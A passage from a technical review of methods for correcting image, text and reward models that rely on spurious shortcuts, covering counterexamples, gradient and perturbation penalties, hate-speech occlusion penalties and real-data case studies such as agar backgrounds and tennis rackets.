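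If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person corrects the label and leaves the explanation alone. CAIPI's design assumes that a wrong prediction also has a wrong explanation, although a classifier can base a wrong prediction on the right patch of lung. If the prediction is right for the wrong reasons, the person marks which features in LIME's explanation are irrelevant.

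For each marked feature, CAIPI then makes c counterexamples, which keep the label but change that feature. With three marked features and c = 5, it makes 15 counterexamples. The new value can be random, a fixed alternative, or a value from another training example of the same class. Copying from the same class is risky when the shortcut is strong. If 90% of the pneumonia images have the hospital tag, about 90% of the counterexamples made this way will still have it.

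Choosing uncertain examples could also be a problem. A classifier with a strong shortcut is often confident and correct on images that contain the shortcut. An algorithm that selects uncertain examples will tend to skip these images, so the person may rarely see the predictions that most need correcting.

### Why counterexamples change a linear model

A support vector machine, or SVM, is a linear classifier that looks for the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 in the direction of its label. Suppose it sees two features of a radiograph, the state of the lungs and the hospital tag. Both are +1 in patients with pneumonia and −1 in healthy ones. Leaving out the constant term, the weights must satisfy

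$$w_{\text{lung}} + w_{\text{tag}} \ge 1$$

If the size of the weights is the sum of their squares, the smallest solution is 0.5 for each, so the classifier relies on the tag as much as on the lungs. Now add a counterexample with the same diseased lungs and no tag, still labelled as pneumonia. It adds the condition

$$w_{\text{lung}} - w_{\text{tag}} \ge 1$$

The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are 1 for the lungs and 0 for the tag. Both images now score exactly 1, and since they differ only in the tag, its weight has to be zero. Teso and Kersting make the same argument for any number of features. Counterexamples on the margin must all get the same score, which pushes the model toward weights for which the differences between them don't affect the score.

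The argument holds only if the replacement would have made the old classifier do worse. If the counterexample had made the tag stronger, say from +1 to +2, the old weights would have given it a score of 1.5. The counterexample would already have met the condition, so nothing would have changed.

Counterexamples are also closely related to occlusion scores. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions*, let an expert supply the correct occlusion score s* for a feature, whatever it is. The model's output on the full input should be the label y. Its output with feature i replaced should therefore be

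$$f(x \text{ without feature } i) = y - s^*$$

so they add the masked input to the training data with y − s* as its label. If s* is 0, the masked input keeps its original label and is exactly the kind of counterexample that CAIPI would produce. CAIPI's counterexamples therefore train the model towards an occlusion score of zero for the marked feature, even though the explanation on the screen came from LIME.

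Zero is the wrong target score for a feature that matters a little. Michiels and colleagues showed this with data generated by a known linear formula with five inputs. When they marked the least important input as irrelevant in each new example, as a CAIPI user might, the model's error grew beyond the range of the chart. When they instead supplied the correct score for that input, the error fell quickly towards zero. With a model made of decision trees and trained on house prices, zero targets didn't increase the error so dramatically, but they still gave worse results than no explanation feedback at all.

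A program that knows the formula can easily supply the correct score, but this is much harder for a person. In one small test, on predicting which passengers survived the Titanic, the researchers turned the phrase "women and children first" into rough scores, which worked better than marking the remaining features as irrelevant. This is encouraging, but few tasks have such a convenient rule. For a radiograph, someone would have to decide how much the signs of a portable scanner should count.

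### From 48% to 82% with one counterexample per image

The main image experiment in the CAIPI paper used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Teso and Kersting put a 4-by-4-pixel square in a random corner of each picture. The square's shade depended on the picture's class in the training set but was random in the test set. Without corrections, a simple neural network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one counterexample per training picture, with the square's pixels randomized, raised this to 82%. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues reached 85%, and three or five counterexamples per picture did better than that.

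Adding counterexamples removed two thirds of the network's errors, which is a large effect. Every training picture got its counterexamples automatically, so the test involved no queries or explanations. It therefore shows that breaking the link between square and label in the training data reduces errors, but not that the full CAIPI loop would have reduced them as much.

A single counterexample per picture is not quite enough. If each counterexample gets one of the ten shades at random, the shade still matches the class in 55% of all the training pictures, far above the 10% expected by chance. With five counterexamples per picture, the figure falls to 25%, so the square is a weaker clue but still a useful one.

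Teso and Kersting ran the full loop, including queries and LIME, on a simpler problem designed by Ross and colleagues. The images are 5 by 5 pixels in four colours, and two rules each separate the classes. In one class, the four corners have the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all have different colours; in the other, neither is true. Labels alone can't identify the intended rule, so Teso and Kersting picked one and had the program mark any pixels outside it.

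The counterexamples had little effect on an ordinary SVM, which keeps the sum of the squared weights small (an L2 penalty) and had difficulty learning either rule. An SVM with an L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections favoured. The difference probably comes from how each penalty treats redundant features. If three features share a total weight of 1 equally, the L2 penalty is 1/3, but if nine do, it is only 1/9, so the L2 penalty favours using both rules at once. The L1 penalty is 1 in both cases. A correction can therefore fail because of a routine choice about the classifier, even when the annotator's marks are perfect.

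In a third experiment, on the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, corrections steadily improved the explanations. However, the researchers decided which words were relevant using a statistical procedure that selected about a fifth of the vocabulary. Such a procedure could well select a word like "Posting", which was an excellent predictor in the original data. They had removed the headers and footers beforehand, which eliminated the most obvious shortcuts. The paper also reports a questionnaire about trust, but all the corrections in the experiments came from programs that marked every wrongly highlighted feature and nothing else.

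### Penalising the gradient

Ross and colleagues leave the training data alone and change the loss. Let A be 1 for each feature d of example n that the annotator marks as irrelevant, and 0 elsewhere. With p for the predicted probability of class k and y for the true label, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

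The first term rewards right answers. The second is the explanation penalty, which grows when a small change to a marked feature would change the predictions. The third is weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps all the model's weights θ small.

Using log-probabilities keeps the penalty effective when the model is confident. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the model's raw score, a factor of about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A penalty on that gradient would be tiny for a confident model, however much it relied on the tag. The gradient of the sum of the two log-probabilities is (1 − 2p) times that of the raw score, a factor of 0.98 in size at the same p. The researchers report that log-probabilities performed best in practice.

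They tested the method on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with grey squares that CAIPI's developers later borrowed. Their network classified 96% of the test images correctly on ordinary digits. On the decoy version, its accuracy was 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. With all the squares marked, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits. Weight decay was the same with and without the marks, so the marks caused the recovery.

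The method also worked with tabular data. Ross and colleagues joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. The network averaged 92% accuracy with both sets and 81% when the flower measurements were missing from the test set. After they penalised reliance on the flower measurements, accuracy was almost the same with or without them. LIME, a masking method, found only one important feature in the unpenalised network, a tumour measurement, although the drop in accuracy shows that the network also relied on the flower measurements. An annotator who saw only LIME's explanation would have had no reason to mark the flower measurements, but the simulated annotator marked them because it had been given the answer in advance.

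Without marks, the network always learned the corner rule on the 5 by 5 images. The penalty needed marks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to make it switch to the other rule. When every training batch included some marked images, 50 were enough. With some marks but too few for a full switch, the network used a mixture of both rules, so a partial correction may leave a model still relying partly on the shortcut.

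Engineers can't use held-out data with the same shortcut to choose the penalty strength, λ₁, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising it until the penalty and the main loss are about the same size. Setting λ₁ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger λ₁, the labels had too little influence on training and the network did no better than guessing.

If nobody has marked the spurious features, one proposal is to train a network, then train another with a penalty for relying on the features the first used most. This can be repeated, and an expert can then choose between the resulting networks. On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to produce a network that did not rely on the grey squares, but after several more rounds some of the networks began to use them again.

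#### When the heatmap improves and the accuracy doesn't

An explanation penalty can make explanations look better without improving predictions. *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) applied a penalty to Grad-CAM heatmaps on decoy Fashion-MNIST. It compared perfect masks of the planted square ("ignore this") with perfect masks of the clothing ("look here"). Overlap between heatmap and clothing, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.27 without feedback to 0.65 with "ignore this" and 0.44 with "look here". Accuracy fell from 87.65% to 85.53% and 85.20%, respectively.

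The uncorrected score of 87.65% suggests that this network hardly relied on the square, since the simpler network in the CAIPI experiment got only 48%. The penalty slightly lowered accuracy, but Hagos and colleagues think the better heatmaps outweigh the loss. That is hard to accept if the aim is to remove a shortcut, because overlap with the clothing measures how plausible the heatmaps look. Their comparison of the two kinds of feedback is useful, and "ignore this" gave both higher accuracy and more overlap with the clothing. They caution that real annotations won't always be this accurate.

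### Training for stable predictions

A model can rely on a feature even when its gradient with respect to that feature is zero at the training images. Suppose a classifier gives a pneumonia probability of 0.90 when the tag's brightness is above 0.7 and 0.55 when it is below. If the tag in the image has a brightness of 1, the output is flat there, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero. But replacing the tag with a grey of 0.4 lowers the output by 0.35.

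In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) show that this weakness is general. In a small two-dimensional example, a network trained with a gradient penalty learned a boundary that ignored the marked feature at every training point but bent towards it between those points. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, but weight decay makes the model less sensitive to all features, including the ones it should use. The researchers also prove, for a simpler type of model, that a gradient penalty only gives stable predictions if the model is very smooth overall.

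Their alternative is to change the marked features during training and require the prediction to stay right:

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m),\, y\big)$$

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, m is 1 at marked pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. The second term uses the change to the marked pixels that increases the loss most, with no pixel changing by more than κ. This is a harder version of CAIPI's counterexamples, which also keep the label but change the feature at random.

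Finding the worst change is too hard for a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. One averages over random noise, another searches for a damaging change step by step, and the last calculates a range that must contain every possible output. They tested these on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which a decoy that reveals the label fills half of the image, on a randomly chosen side.

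| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst digit |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.1% | 10.5% |
| Random noise | 29.5% | 19.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Search for damaging changes | 67.6% | 51.4% |
| Search plus gradient penalty | 96.9% | 95.8% |

Neither method did well alone, but together they nearly solved the problem. A calculation in the paper helps explain why changing the marked features isn't enough when there are many of them. It uses a linear model with D irrelevant inputs that each equal the label, and one relevant input that equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. After training with random noise added to the irrelevant inputs, the relevant input gets a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, that weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant input and 0.09 for a hundred. The noise in a hundred inputs averages out, so the model can still predict the label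 from them. The same applies to the decoy images, where every pixel in the decoy half revealed the label.

These results may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose their settings on validation images in which the decoy didn't match the digit. Most teams don't have data without the shortcut.

They also tried datasets with naturally occurring shortcuts. In ISIC, a collection of skin images, about half of the harmless lesions have a colourful patch beside them and none of the cancerous ones do. Search plus gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%. Accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 70.4%, and with the gradient penalty alone it fell to 63.2%. The uncorrected classifier probably treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer, so it raised many false alarms but also caught more cancers. The correction reduced reliance on the patch and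 improved accuracy on the worst group, the usual summary figure. A clinic would still have to lower the threshold for a cancer warning before using the corrected model.

### Training for stable explanations

Ghitu and colleagues combine the two ideas in a single penalty, which they call "robustly right for the right reasons". It requires the gradient at the marked features to be small at the training image and also to stay small when those features change:

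$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \varepsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|$$

If this gradient stays below δ everywhere within distance ε, then changing the marked features by up to ε changes the output by at most δε. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 5, the limit is 0.05. If the grey patch that replaces a hospital tag is within a distance of 5 from the original pixels, the tag's occlusion score can't exceed 0.05. The penalty therefore limits the occlusion score without computing it, unlike the penalty that Kennedy and colleagues used on hate speech classifiers.

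As before, the maximum has to be approximated, and the paper offers random sampling, a step-by-step search and a calculated upper limit. Only the upper limit gives a guarantee. The table shows worst-group accuracy on five datasets, and its column for stable explanations gives the best result of the three versions.

| Dataset | No correction | Gradient penalty | Stable predictions plus gradient penalty | Stable explanations |
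|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| Skin images with planted squares | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 78.1% |
| Film reviews with planted words | 0.1% | 64.7% | not tested | 83.0% |
| Skin images with real patches (ISIC) | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 78.2% |
| Plant leaves | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 82.3% |

For the film reviews, Ghitu and colleagues added "spielberg" to the start of every positive training review and "jonah" to every negative one, then inserted one of the two words at random in the test reviews. The method also improved results on a small subset of ImageNet with human-approved masks, where the model became relatively more sensitive to the object than to its surroundings.

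The gains are consistent, but a user has to know which version to pick. The random version was best on the real skin patches but worse than the earlier combined method on the leaves, and the reverse was true of the search version. The version with the guarantee did well on both but lost accuracy quickly when the network's size changed.

#### How many images, and how good the masks must be

Marking every image takes a lot of work, so the study also varied the share of training images with masks. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that masks on 20% of the images can be enough. On Decoy MNIST, the version with the guarantee performed about equally well with any share above zero, while the older methods got worse quickly as masks became scarce. The planted square looks much the same in every image, so a network that learns to ignore it in some images will probably ignore it in the others. Hospital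 tags vary more, so masks on 20% of the images may not cover every kind.

In a first attempt at the comparison with the older methods, the researchers kept weight decay fixed and found that the share of masks made hardly any difference to the methods that used weight decay. They suspect that weight decay, rather than the masks, produced much of the improvement in earlier work, or was at least necessary for it. For the final comparison, they reduced weight decay in proportion to the number of masks. The older methods therefore had less of both, and their decline doesn't show how much they needed the masks. Any study of this kind should include a model with the same weight decay and no masks.

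Inaccurate masks did more damage than missing ones. The researchers moved masks away from the square, shifted them slightly, shrank them or enlarged them. Enlarged masks hurt most, because they also trained the model to ignore part of the object. Shrunken masks had very little effect, which is a little surprising, since the unmarked rest of the square had the same shade and could have served as the shortcut. The paper advises putting effort into accurate masks instead of more masks. An annotator who is unsure where a tag ends should probably draw the box too small.

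Even accurate masks cover only the shortcuts that somebody has found. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with these masks may rely more on the remaining shortcuts, but their experiments couldn't show this because each dataset had only one planted shortcut.

### Edited images and different teachers

Bender and colleagues generate counterexamples, which are edited images that change the classifier's answer but, in a teacher's judgement, not the true class. The system goes through the whole dataset generating these, retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

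Their simplest test uses pictures of a small square on a plain background. The classifier must judge the square's brightness, but the background covers many more pixels and nearly always matches the square in brightness. With 1,000 training images and a correlation of 0.96, the original classifier scored 51.1%, averaged over groups with and without the match. The corrected classifier scored 94.5%, and the best competing method scored 78.6%. In a smile-recognition task on portraits with a planted copyright tag, correction raised accuracy from 51.3% to 79.6%. On the ovarian follicles, it raised accuracy from 65.9% to 83.9%. One competing method did better on the tissue images from several hospitals, with 81.3% against 78.7%, but the researchers had given all the competing methods perfect information about which images contained the shortcut.

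The method worked even when the shortcut matched the label in every training image, because the generator creates exceptions. Methods that give more weight to exceptions already in the training data can't help in that case, because there are none.

In most of these experiments, the teacher was an "oracle" network trained on data without the planted correlation. In practice, anyone with such a network could use it instead of correcting the original model.

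On the pictures of squares, with a weaker correlation of 0.6, Bender and colleagues compared four teachers: the oracle, a human, a program that checked whether the edit fell inside a mask of the relevant area, and a teacher that answered at random. The first three improved the classifier, and the oracle did best. The random teacher reduced it to chance, so the improvement came from the content of the answers and not just from extra training images. In visual question answering, by contrast, random annotations have helped about as much as real ones.

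The result with human participants is valuable because few studies in this literature include them, but judging whether a small square changed from dark to light takes no expertise. A pathologist deciding whether an edited cell is still a cancer cell will make mistakes, and each mistake adds a wrong label to the training data. The experiment with the random teacher shows what would happen if there were enough wrong labels.

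Bender and colleagues also propose a way to choose between models when the validation data contains the shortcut. They count how often the teacher accepts the edits as real changes of class. If the classifier switches from "growing" to "primordial" only when the cells around the egg change, the teacher will accept nearly every edit. This measure requires a reliable teacher and more of the teacher's time, but no clean data.

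### Stated reasons for a preference

People can also name the relevant feature in words when they give feedback. In preference learning, a person compares two attempts at a task and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to give that attempt a higher score. Engineers then use the reward model to train a robot or another AI system. A choice between two attempts contains very little information. If the person always prefers a robot arm picking up a large red box to one picking up a small blue box, the reward model can't learn from those choices whether size or colour matters.

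Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and the reward model represents each attempt τ as a vector φ(τ). The method splits φ(τ) into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel}(\tau) = \frac{\phi(\tau)^{\top}\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp}(\tau) = \phi(\tau) - \phi_{\parallel}(\tau)$$

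Training then requires the first part to account for the preference by itself. In the stricter of two versions, the remainder must contribute the same reward to both attempts. If size lies along the reason and colour in the remainder, colour can no longer explain the choice. The method addresses the same ambiguity without occluding features or marking any as irrelevant.

The planted shortcut was the colour of the larger cube, which the researchers swapped for the test. A reward model trained without reasons on camera images of one picking task preferred the right attempt in only 16.7% of test pairs. Guessing would get 50%, so the model clearly relied on colour. With a second training task, accuracy was still 16.7% without reasons, but adding reasons raised it to 70.7%. With four tasks, it was 53.3% without reasons and 96.0% with them. Part of that improvement came from the extra tasks, because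 the larger cube was red in two of the four tasks and blue in the other two, so colour was no longer a consistent clue.

Giving reasons for a quarter of the pairs produced most of the gain in accuracy. When the model received the state of the simulation instead of images, accuracy on the picking task was 54.0% with no reasons, 78.3% with reasons for 25% of the pairs and 82.0% with reasons for all of them. But every reason in this experiment was the same sentence about the larger cube, so the remaining reasons added little information. Using sixteen different wordings of the reason raised accuracy to 86.7%.

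Hwang and colleagues also tested varied reasons on tasks where a robot pushes an object and the background colour was the shortcut. Accuracy on swapped backgrounds rose from 36.7% to 79.3% on one task and from 22.7% to 90.0% on the other. A program chose each preference using the simulator's true reward, then drew the reason from that reward's components, favouring those that had contributed most to the difference in reward, so its reasons were nearly always true. A person who prefers one attempt to another may not know why, or may give a plausible reason that did not influence the choice, and the method would then tie the reward to the wrong feature.

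## Correction studies on real text and image data

Tests of correction methods on real data are more realistic than tests with planted shortcuts, but less exact, because nobody knows how much the model relied on the shortcut before correction. When researchers plant a grey square in an image, they know where it is, what it predicts and how to build a test set without it. They have none of this information about a shortcut in real data. The cue may be partly legitimate evidence or spread over the whole input, and there may be no clean test set.

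### Group names in hate speech

Kennedy and colleagues provide the clearest case of correcting a model through its occlusion scores. They trained BERT to detect hate speech using 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Of these posts, 2,027 were labeled "hate". The classifier flagged a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa as hate speech, apparently because it contained the word "black".

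The researchers averaged each word's Sampling and Occlusion score over the test posts to find out which words most influenced the predictions. Slurs ranked highest, but "jews", "islam", "muslim", "mexican" and "mosques" were also among the top 20. So were "nitrous" and "niro", possibly because BERT splits rare words into pieces and these two begin like a racial slur.

The researchers chose the words to correct by looking through the most heavily weighted words in a simple linear classifier and picking 25 that identify groups, including "muslim", "jews", "black", "gay", "women" and "religion". The occlusion scores therefore revealed BERT's problem but did not determine which words to correct. For example, "mosques" had the fourth-highest average score in BERT but isn't on the list.

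They then added the squared scores of the listed words to the training loss:

$$L = L' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

L′ is the ordinary classification loss, S is the list, φ(w) is the occlusion score of word w in the text x, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The scores are in log-odds of "hate". Suppose masking a group name lowers the log-odds by 2, which takes the probability from 0.88 to 0.50. The penalty for that word is 0.4 if α is 0.1, and 4 if α is 1. Because the score is squared, a name whose presence lowers the log-odds by 2 gets the same penalty.

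Training took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training with plain occlusion and 4 times as long with Sampling and Occlusion, for which the researchers cut the number of sampled contexts from 20 to 5. These increases are manageable, especially since an earlier gradient-based penalty reportedly made training take 30 times as long.

They measured false alarms on 12,500 New York Times articles containing the listed words, assuming that the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations. A classifier that never flags anything would score 100% on these articles, so they also measured F1 on held-out Gab posts. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful posts that get flagged). The table shows averages and standard deviations over ten training runs.

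| Correction | F1 on Gab | Accuracy on New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 77.8% ± 4.8 |
| Delete the 25 words | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 89.8% ± 3.8 |
| Plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 89.4% ± 4.3 |
| Sampling and Occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2% ± 5.0 |
| Sampling and Occlusion, α = 1 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 90.1% ± 2.6 |

Deleting group names from every text removes more than half of the false alarms, but recall on Gab falls from 66.8% to 60.1% because a group's name is often part of what makes a post hateful. The plain occlusion penalty gives almost the same overall performance, but it lowers precision from 69.9% to 60.6% while raising recall to 69.7%.

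At α = 0.1, Sampling and Occlusion has a much higher F1 than plain occlusion (69.5 compared with 64.1), but it still flags about 2,100 of the newspaper articles, compared with about 1,300 for plain occlusion. The same α evidently produces different amounts of correction with the two scores, so it is fairer to compare them at similar newspaper accuracy. With the stronger Sampling and Occlusion penalty, which makes newspaper accuracy similar, its F1 is 2.6 points higher than that of plain occlusion, about twice the standard error. Sampling and Occlusion is probably better, but by less than the gap at α = 0.1 suggests. The small rise in F1 over the uncorrected classifier, from 67.9 to 69.5, could easily be chance.

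Kennedy and colleagues suggest that Sampling and Occlusion does better because it lets the model use a name together with its context. Suppose a name raises the log-odds by 2 in a hostile sentence and lowers it by 0.5 in a harmless one. Plain occlusion penalises the increase of 2 whenever the hostile sentence appears in training. Sampling and Occlusion averages over sampled contexts before applying the penalty. If one context in five is hostile, the average is (2 − 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0, so there is no penalty. The model can still use the name as evidence in hostile sentences, as people do.

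After the correction, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of average scores, and words such as "poisoned", "infection" and "punished" entered the top 20. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had learned from the context. But "stayed", "alive" and "ought" also entered the top 20, and these look more like new quirks the model picked up from the Gab data.

The benefit also depends on where the classifier is used. Kennedy and colleagues tested the Gab classifiers on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The uncorrected classifier had an F1 of 42.8, and every corrected version scored lower, between 39.1 and 41.9. Group names may well be good evidence of hate speech on Stormfront, so a classifier that relies on them less would do worse there. Classifiers trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab improved with correction, from 53.8 to between 55.3 and 56.9, although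 the uncorrected score varied a lot between runs.

#### The attempt to reproduce it

In *Reproducibility Report*, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) reran the experiments with the original code on a different graphics card. Their scores on Gab were lower than the original ones, but the trade-off between F1 and newspaper accuracy was similar. The weaker Sampling and Occlusion penalty had the best F1, at 64.2, with a newspaper accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 60.1 and 70.5% for the uncorrected classifier. Plain occlusion had the worst F1, at 56.5, and the best newspaper accuracy, at 90.2%.

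Their conclusions about the original claims don't fit these numbers very well. They report being unable to confirm that Sampling and Occlusion improves on word deletion mainly through better recall, but in their results recall is 10.2 points higher and precision 2.7 points higher, almost the same as the original differences of 9.0 and 2.6. They also report confirming the improvements for classifiers trained on Stormfront, but with the stronger penalty, those classifiers' accuracy on newspaper text fell from 91.9% to 90.9%.

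On a new dataset of tweets, the plain occlusion penalty raised F1 from 51.6 to 69.1. The gain is surprisingly large for a penalty meant to reduce false alarms on other kinds of text, and it needs another replication. Purohit and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't have time to repeat the Sampling and Occlusion runs as often as they wanted.

People can also give feedback on text by marking the evidence a model should use instead of the evidence it should ignore. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2022) trained sentiment classifiers using passages that people had highlighted as relevant. These classifiers did about as well as ordinary ones on data from the same source as the training data, and significantly better on data from other sources. The highlights gave no such benefit for natural language inference, the task of deciding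 whether one sentence follows from another.

### The agar under the leaves

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, studied a sugar beet disease with plant scientists. They cut small discs from healthy and fungus-infected leaves, placed them on agar (a nutrient jelly) and took 2,410 images over several days. They trained one network on ordinary colour images and another on hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light for each pixel, including some that people can't see.

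Averaged over the healthy and infected classes, accuracy was 89% for the colour network and 99% for the hyperspectral network. The 99% figure was suspicious because only about half of the infected discs had visible spots. Grad-CAM heatmaps for the hyperspectral network highlighted the leaf in healthy samples and the agar in infected ones, even when there were obvious spots. The researchers then measured the light reflected by the agar and found that it differed between the two groups. This is independent evidence that the network could have used the agar as a shortcut, though it doesn't show how much it did.

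A biologist looked at the heatmaps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis. The researchers therefore made a mask of everything outside the leaf in each image and retrained both networks with a gradient penalty on the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses. The new heatmaps for the hyperspectral network stayed on the leaf and often picked out the spots. However, the researchers had chosen the penalty's strength by looking at the heatmaps, so the improved maps are weak evidence that the correction worked.

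Accuracy is more informative, but the original test images had the same agar problem as the training images. The researchers therefore replaced the background of every test image with a uniform colour, in effect occluding all of the agar. They did this twice, using a different colour each time.

| Background of the test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original agar | 99% | 95% |
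| Average colour of the backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network does better than the original with both artificial backgrounds, so the correction helped. It is much less certain how much the original network relied on the agar, because it lost 18 points with one replacement value and 49 with the other, which left it no better than guessing. The corrected network still lost 8 or 13 points, depending on the replacement value, either because it still relied somewhat on the agar or because the artificial backgrounds disrupted its predictions.

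The leaves may contain a shortcut too. The infected plants had spent 48 hours in humid plastic bags after the researchers sprayed them with spores, while the control discs came from untreated plants. If the bags changed the leaves, a network could detect that change instead of the disease, and masking the background would not prevent this.

The correction was less successful on ordinary colour images. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the heatmaps still showed some reliance on the background at every penalty strength the researchers tried. They think the disease is easier to recognise in the hyperspectral images, so the network trained on those had a better cue to use instead of the background. This seems plausible, and it suggests a limit on correction in general, since telling a model to ignore a cue doesn't supply evidence that the images lack.

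Schramowski and colleagues also corrected a classifier that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. Its heatmaps moved away from the tag, and its accuracy on five kinds of object fell from 78% to 73%. We would expect a drop if the test photographs have the same tags, but without a test on untagged horses it is hard to tell whether the correction worked or just made the classifier worse.

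### Hiding people to test for tennis rackets

Occlusion can also test for a pattern across a whole dataset. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with the objects outlined by hand. They covered one type of object with grey boxes and counted how often the classifier's prediction about another type changed. When they hid the people in photographs of tennis rackets, the prediction of whether a racket was present changed 63% of the time.

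For one of these photographs, a gradient-based heatmap made it look as if the classifier did not rely on the person. But the classifier failed to detect the racket when the researchers removed the person, and still detected a racket when they removed the racket. An annotator who trusted the heatmap would not have known to correct the classifier's reliance on the person.

The researchers tested about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the classifier's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Some of the 29 would have been hard to guess from the data. People appear in 54% of all photographs and in 54% of those with a toothbrush, so a person's presence gives almost no information about whether there is a toothbrush, but the classifier relied on it. Seeing a cat also made the classifier less likely to report a necktie. In a separate experiment, the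 researchers created strong correlations between 13 pairs of objects, and for five of them the classifier's accuracy barely fell. Counting which objects appear together therefore doesn't reliably show which ones a model relies on, so the model itself has to be tested.

#### Adding and removing objects

To correct the classifier, Plumb and colleagues added edited copies of training photographs until the second object no longer predicted the first. For example, a set of 200 photographs might have 90 with both a racket and a person, 90 with neither, 10 with only a racket and 10 with only a person. The method covers the person in 40 copies of the photographs with both, and covers the racket in another 40. It also pastes a racket into 40 copies of the photographs with neither, and a person into another 40. The set then has 90 photographs of each kind, so the presence of a person no longer predicts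 a racket.

The rackets need to be covered too, even though the people are the spurious feature. If only the people were covered, every photograph with a grey box would contain a racket, and the box would become a new shortcut. CAIPI's counterexamples could have the same problem if their replacement value is easy to recognise.

For the full COCO data, the researchers retrained only the model's last layer and tested the model on unedited photographs, averaging the results over the 29 pairs. When they weighted photographs with and without the second object equally, average precision, a summary of precision at different levels of recall, rose from 46.2 to 47.3. On the original mix of photographs, it fell slightly, from 64.1 to 63.7. On UnRel, a dataset of objects in unusual situations, it rose from 38.9 to 41.3.

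These improvements are small. The gap in detection between photographs with and without the second object shrank by 14%, and the gap in false alarms shrank by 28%. Plumb and colleagues point out that a method could shrink such gaps just by getting worse on the easy photographs, so the small rise in precision is more convincing.

The correction had a much larger effect on a classifier that told runways from streets. Hiding the aeroplanes changed its answer for 50.7% of the runway photographs. After retraining, average precision rose from 48.9 to 83.2 on the balanced mix and fell from 95.0 to 92.8 on the original mix. It is debatable whether the aeroplanes count as spurious, because an aeroplane on the ground is good evidence of a runway, but the correction makes sense if the classifier has to recognise empty runways.

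#### Two estimates of the same reliance

Comparing real photographs with and without people gives a second estimate of how much the classifier relied on people. The classifier found 86.6% of the rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in photographs without, a difference of 45 points. If nearly all of the predictions that changed when grey boxes covered the people were missed rackets, the boxes lowered detection to about 24%, well below the 41.2% in photographs without people.

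The boxes may have exaggerated the effect by adding something strange to the picture. The comparison between real photographs is also imperfect, because a racket without a player may be lying on a table, closer to the camera or partly hidden in a bag. Both estimates indicate that the classifier relied heavily on people, but neither shows exactly how much.

### Coloured patches and court records

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, tried to correct the shortcut in the ISIC skin images, where a coloured patch is a sign that the lesion is harmless. They explained the network's predictions with contextual decomposition, which splits each layer's output into the part that comes from a chosen group of pixels and the rest. They then penalised any importance that this method attributed to the patches.

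A program, not a person, marked the patches. It divided each image into regions and selected those whose colour was far from a typical white skin tone. This takes little effort even for thousands of images, but on a patient with darker skin the rule could mark the skin itself as irrelevant. The researchers also noticed that the correction seemed to work best on patches whose colour differed most from skin.

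On test images without patches, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.87, the corrected network 0.89, and a network trained only on images without patches 0.88. The penalty therefore gained just 0.01 over deleting the images with patches, which the same colour rule can identify. Deleting images would do more harm in a smaller dataset, and would leave nothing to train on if every image had the shortcut.

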